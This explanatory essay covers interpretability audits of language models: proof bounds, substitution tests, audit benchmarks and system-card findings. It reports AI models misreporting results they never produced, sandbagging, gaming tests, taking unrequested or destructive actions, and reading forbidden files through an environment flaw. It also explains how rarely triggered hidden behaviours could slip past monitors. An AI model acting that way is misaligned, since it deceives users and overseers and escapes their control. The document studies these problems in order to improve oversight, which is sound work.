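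An autoencoder could have absorbed this constant into its bias vector $b$. The decomposition keeps it as a separate part that researchers can remove, but they still have to work out what it does. The graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them, so even a perfect decomposition would leave much of the computation unexplained. The method has not yet been used on a model close to the size of Llama-7B.

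### Proving a bound on performance

A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps to prove something about the model. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, researchers write a program $V$, called a verifier, that takes the model's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$ and returns a guaranteed minimum:

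$$\text{accuracy}(\theta)\ \ge\ V(\theta,E).$$

Checking every input would give the exact accuracy but quickly becomes impractical. A model that reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has 16.8 million possible inputs. A good explanation lets the verifier cover many inputs at once, so the proof needs less computation. A less accurate explanation gives a weaker bound on accuracy, so the strength of the bound measures how faithful the explanation is.

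The verifier has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part of a model gives the correct answer a margin of 2 on 90% of inputs and 0.5 on the rest. The unexplained part might lower the margin by up to $r$. The answer is therefore certain to be correct only if the explained margin is larger than $r$.

| Largest possible effect of the unexplained part ($r$) | Guaranteed accuracy |
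|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2.5 | 0% |

The model might answer every input correctly in all three cases. The bound falls only because the verifier can't rule out that the unexplained part does harm.

Small errors can grow into a serious problem over several steps. If each step can triple the error it receives and add 0.1 of its own, the possible error grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four steps, enough to make the guarantee in this example useless. Gross and colleagues identify compounding errors with no known structure as a key obstacle to compact proofs.

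One suggestion is that estimating typical errors, instead of assuming the worst, might help. If 100 independent errors each add or subtract 0.1, their total is typically about 1 but could be as large as 10. The estimate would be much more useful than the worst case, but it would no longer guarantee a limit on the total error, and it could be badly wrong if the errors were not independent.

A component doesn't need a recognisable meaning for a verifier to account for it. If an activation is constant, the verifier can calculate its effect from the weights and include it exactly, even though a probe would find nothing in it. But if the verifier leaves a critical component in the unexplained remainder, the bound has to allow for a very large effect. In Llama-7B, leaving out the super weight alone could make the bound useless.

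The bounds in the 2024 paper are for one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. These models have no feed-forward blocks or normalisation, which create massive activations in Llama and determine much of their effect.

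## What can an audit conclude while critical components stay unexplained?

An interpretability audit inspects a model's internals to find, or rule out, a hidden behaviour or objective. It can show that a model has a particular behaviour even if most of the model remains unexplained. It can't currently guarantee that a model has no hidden behaviour, though it can provide evidence against one. Unexplained critical components are only part of the reason, because a hidden behaviour could depend on components that the model hardly needs for anything else.

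### Finding a behaviour and ruling one out

An auditor needs only one clear example to show that a model sometimes invents test results, but showing that it never does would require knowing how it responds to every input it could receive.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a published report on how the developer tested the model, contains such an example. In a chat where the model could not run code, an early version wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had run neither. Anthropic's researchers examined the activations with a natural language autoencoder, a network that turns an activation into a written description. The descriptions at those words referred to an invented experiment.

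The transcript alone shows that the report was false. The activations add some evidence that the model wasn't simply confused. The descriptions could be wrong, since they also come from a neural network, but auditors can check a doubtful finding with further tests without having to explain the rest of the model.

A claim of absence seems to need much more, and a simple argument suggests that no audit can support one yet:

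1. To rule out a hidden behaviour, an audit has to cover every part of the model that could produce it.
2. A critical component that nobody can explain is a gap in that coverage.
3. So an audit can't rule out hidden behaviours in a model that has such components.

### Does ruling something out require full coverage?

It does if "ruling out" means giving a guarantee. A proof about a model has to assume the worst about anything it leaves unexplained.

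But people often mean something weaker. If a search would probably have found a problem and didn't, that is evidence that there isn't one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that finds such behaviours 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If $p$ is the initial probability and $d$ is the detection rate, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

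$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.9}\approx 1.1\%.$$

The auditor doesn't have to explain every component to reach this conclusion, but does have to know the detection rate.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. Misalignment here means goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intended. The conclusion combines four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. Each kind alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable as long as they wouldn't all fail for the same reason.

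For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

### Testing a component without explaining it

The argument also depends on the possibility that an unexplained critical component does something auditors haven't detected. Auditors can test this without knowing what the component is for by using mean ablation, which fixes the component at its average value. The component passes this substitution test if the average loss rises by less than some tolerance, such as 0.001 nats.

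A model with a hidden behaviour has to distinguish the situations where it acts from those where it doesn't, and a component fixed at one value can't help it do this. If an auditor fixes an unexplained component and the model behaves the same way, the component's variation doesn't matter on the inputs tested. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B pass this test, so an auditor could treat them as covered by the audit even without knowing why training produced them.

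Some critical components, such as the 90 keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fail the test. Nobody knows what their variation represents, so the argument's second premise still stands for them.

### What a passed test can miss

A passed test covers only the inputs that the auditor tried, and an average can hide a large change on a rare input. Suppose a component carries the signal for a hidden behaviour that occurs on one input in 100,000. Fixing the component shifts the loss on that input by 10 nats, which means that the probability of the next token changes by a factor of about 22,000. The average shift is

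$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times 10=0.0001 \text{ nats},$$

which is a tenth of the tolerance. The component passes, although it controls the hidden behaviour completely. With this tolerance, the test would detect the behaviour only if it occurred on at least one input in 10,000.

Reporting the largest change on any single input would solve part of the problem, because a shift of 10 nats is easy to notice, but the test set would have to include the trigger.

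| Inputs tested | Chance of including a one-in-100,000 trigger |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

The evidence that the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B hardly varies came from 100 texts. Someone who deliberately planted a trigger could make it occur in far fewer than one in 100 texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{22}$ possible five-token sequences, so random testing would almost certainly not find the one chosen as the trigger.

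Roughly 110 tokens in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary (about 0.35%) don't develop massive activations when they come first in a text. Always adding the same start token would probably prevent this, but these exceptions show that a value can look constant on ordinary text and still change on unusual input.

A component with a truly constant value can also be part of a switch if the attention it receives varies. In the earlier example, an attention sink took about 97% of the attention, and the other 99 tokens, each with a score of 0, shared the rest. Suppose a trigger phrase changes the head's query so that the sink's score falls from 8 to 0. The other tokens' combined share then rises from about 3% to 99%, and the head starts to write their content into the residual stream.

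The sink's key and value are the same whether a head is active or dormant, so holding the sink's massive activations constant changes nothing. The Llama 2 head that is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia text seems to work roughly this way. The signal that switches the head on comes from the query, so auditors would need to apply the substitution test to the head's output as well as to the sink.

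Components that pass individually may fail together because of redundancy, so auditors should also hold all the unexplained components fixed at once.

### Critical components may be the wrong place to look

A component's importance to the model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Suppose a hidden behaviour depends on a neuron that is active only on a trigger that occurs one time in 100,000, and zeroing the neuron changes the loss there by 10 nats. The average loss then changes by 0.0001 nats. Removing the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small, which isn't critical, changes the average loss by up to 200 times as much. An auditor who examined components from most to least important would reach the neuron very late.

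Research models with planted behaviours can work without the parts that produce those behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B hidden behaviours by training adapters, which are small additions to a model's weight matrices. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, an adapter of the size they used to plant the behaviours has only about 1.6% as many trainable numbers as the matrix. Removing the adapters would restore the original model, which works well. A behaviour that emerged during ordinary training might be harder to separate from the rest of the model.

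Critical components are involved in a hidden behaviour only in the sense that they are involved in everything the model does. Deleting the super weight from Llama-7B would presumably stop any hidden behaviour the model had, but only because the model could no longer write coherent text, so an auditor would learn nothing about the behaviour.

Explaining every critical component wouldn't complete an audit. A few unexplained critical components may even matter less than thousands of unexplained minor ones, especially if the critical ones pass the substitution test.

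### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how well audits work by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models during training, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. The successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

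This shows that an audit can find a hidden objective long before anyone has a complete explanation of the model. It is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and only one team had neither. In *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), auditors with black-box access, who could see the models' inputs and outputs but not their internals, couldn't reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed, which is some evidence that prompting alone can fall short.

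Human teams are expensive and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. Each model was also trained not to confess, using one of two methods.

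The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
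| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Shifting activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Five tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's success rate, on average, from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for those trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations.

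In one case, internal tools made a large difference. A model trained on documents was critical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. An auditing agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, in 8 with sparse autoencoder features, and in 14 with an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. Two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

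None of the internal tools helped to find another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The autoencoder and the activation oracle worked from activations on 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts mentioned an Anthropic researcher, the behaviour might have left little trace in the activations. The agent found the behaviour by having the model write the user's messages, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another. Some of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies.

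Tools that read activations share a weakness with ordinary testing, because activations exist only for inputs that someone has run. Methods that work directly from the weights might avoid this, but researchers have mostly applied them to small models.

Explaining a component doesn't help an audit if the auditor doesn't use the explanation. In the model that wrote code to pass specific tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

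We can use these success rates to work out how reassuring it should be when an audit finds nothing. We again assume that there is a 10% chance of a hidden behaviour before the audit and that the method never raises a false alarm.

| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Chance of a hidden behaviour after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | Hardest group of models, average of all tools | 8.0% |
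| 58.0% | Best tool, all models | 4.5% |
| 86.6% | Best tool, easiest group of models | 1.5% |

On the hardest group, an unsuccessful audit would hardly change the auditor's view. Audits may be even less informative in practice, because Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a stronger investigator would probably do better.

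The assumption about false alarms is also untested. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, the agent knew this, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Models shifted towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment, so false alarms could be common. Including models with no planted behaviour would show how often audits raise false alarms.

### What developers report

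In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic uses interpretability mainly to investigate particular behaviours. In February, it described activation oracles, attribution graphs and autoencoder features as practical tools for this in its tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In June, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that the model's activations indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive.

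The card for Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the method in more detail. Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator the natural language autoencoder and asked it to look for differences between a model's activations and what the model wrote. In some cases, the model left out a caveat that its activations seemed to represent as important. In others, it took a consequential action that the user hadn't asked for, while its activations represented the action as approved by the user. In one long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the model behaved well, but its activations repeatedly represented the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

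Anthropic says that these findings resemble those from earlier models and that none indicates a significant misalignment concern. The investigator looked at transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so the findings can't show how common such cases are in the released version or what the monitoring missed.

The card's reassuring conclusions rest mostly on behavioural evidence. Anthropic looked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by reviewing 500 transcripts from tests of chemical and biological knowledge and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and generally found no signs of it. If a behaviour appears in none of 500 random transcripts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), even if the reviewer recognises every case.

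Anthropic's main behavioural audit ran about 4,100 investigations based on about 2,100 scenarios. The card lists several blind spots, including very long tasks, work with other AI agents and languages other than English. It also says that outside evaluators, not these internal tests, caught several recent incidents. For example, in one of thousands of trials, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to access. The partner then found that an earlier model had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, partly because the models hadn't tried to hide it.

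Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the assessment. The review noted that the draft's list of blind spots omitted the thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that the internal discussion concerned behaviours too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, and called this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. In 4,100 independent random trials, the chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 behaviour at least once would be about 4%. Anthropic's investigations target risky situations and can include dozens of conversations each, so the actual chance may be higher.

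Interpretability could add the most in finding rare behaviours, since a method that found them in the weights wouldn't need to trigger them first. But the method Anthropic describes reads activations from existing transcripts, so it has the same difficulty with rare triggers as the behavioural tests.

A week after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar admission that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Outside critics have objected to some of OpenAI's stronger negative claims. *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* describes the claims about the model's inability to hide messages in ordinary text as unjustified.

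*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* finds Anthropic's card thorough but some of its verdicts too confident, partly because the AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the activation analysis of Mythos 5.1, in which a Claude model investigated and Claude grouped the findings, though people reviewed the results.

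The newer Claude Mythos 5.2 also has an overall misalignment risk rating of "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with this rating but calls Anthropic's marginal risk assessments "a function of vibes".

### Nanda's case and the replies

Some researchers have hoped that interpretability would eventually provide much stronger assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Some also hope to detect deception this way. A capable deceptive model could say whatever its developers wanted to hear, but faking its internal processing would presumably be much harder.

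Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to find this argument convincing. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he says that the argument holds behavioural tests to a higher standard than interpretability. Models store many features in overlapping directions, and the best tools for separating them leave errors. Proving that a model has no circuit for deception is even harder, because an auditor who finds none may have missed it. Nanda asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

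Nanda uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will achieve this for systems much more intelligent than people. But large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that human researchers wouldn't, and Nanda doesn't feel able to predict what those AIs could do.

One reader replied that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough, because developers could run the part they understood and discard the rest. This is the substitution test applied to the whole model. A major advantage is that developers wouldn't need to know whether the discarded part contained anything harmful.

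But current explanations are nowhere near good enough. Another commenter knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the small part of a model it addressed. Nanda also questions what counts as understanding. An autoencoder's reconstruction could carry extra information in the exact values of its features, and those features may not mean quite what their labels suggest. Even if every piece made sense alone, combining a very large number of them might produce something unexpected. Nanda might accept the reply in principle if understanding were defined strictly enough, but doubts that anyone could put it into practice.

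Another objection is that behavioural methods look better in research than they would in practice. Developers work hard to make their products sound friendly and honest, while researchers who plant a behaviour do much less to polish the model's answers. Activations might therefore be more trustworthy relative to text in a commercial model than in a research model. If so, the success of the black-box tools in *AuditBench* may overstate their value. The results from models trained harder against confessing don't clearly support this, since that training made the internal tools less useful too.

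A third commenter doubted that evidence from activations alone would convince others that a model was deceptive. This is a problem for an audit that might delay a product. In the browser-game example, the interpretation of the activations is persuasive largely because the transcript independently shows that the model couldn't have run anything.

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that neither interpretability nor anything else could guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. He still supports using interpretability as part of a portfolio of methods, and particularly favours probes, which are simple and often work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) writes that his team has stopped pursuing complete understanding and now chooses problems where it can test whether a method works on current models.

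Nanda seems right that audits can't provide guarantees, at least with current methods. Even if a model used gated attention and had no massive activations or super weights, auditors would still face reconstruction errors, untested inputs and thousands of unexplained features.

### What an audit report could disclose

Auditors could list in their report the critical components that remain unexplained and what they did about each one. The table gives an example for the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, using published results.

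| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Channels 1,415 and 2,533, layers 2 to 30, at the first token and the first full stop or line break |
| Effect of setting them to zero | Infinite perplexity |
| Effect of setting them to their averages | None measurable |
| Inputs tested | Wikipedia text and five question-answering and reasoning tests |
| Largest change on any single input | Not reported |
| Tested together with other unexplained components | Not reported |
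| Explained | What triggers them, how the weights produce them, and much of their effect on attention |
| Not explained | Why training makes them so large |

The two missing results matter more to an audit than the missing explanation, and an auditor with the model's weights could obtain both results without new theory.

For each negative result, auditors should report how many inputs they tested and how they chose them. If a behaviour appears in none of $n$ random inputs, its rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so 100,000 inputs would rule out rates above about 3 in 100,000. This bound applies only to inputs like those tested, and only if the auditors would have recognised the behaviour. For autoencoders and similar tools, they should also report the first token's reconstruction error separately and state whether the method held attention or normalisation fixed.

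The audit report should say which version of the model the auditors examined, since results from an early version may not apply to the released one. It should also say how they selected transcripts for internal inspection. Ideally, the auditors would run the same tools on similar models with planted behaviours, and on some with nothing planted, then publish the detection and false-alarm rates. Readers could then judge how to interpret the auditors' failure to find anything.

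Auditors could report, for example, that they found no hidden objective in 100,000 conversations, using tools that detected 58% of planted ones. They could add that two groups of critical components remain unexplained, one of which failed the substitution test. No current method can support the stronger conclusion that the model has no hidden objective.

Outsiders need enough detail to check such statements. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability, but did not test the models. Some material should probably go only to independent reviewers. Exact test prompts, for example, could end up in the training data of later models if published, which would make the same tests less informative.
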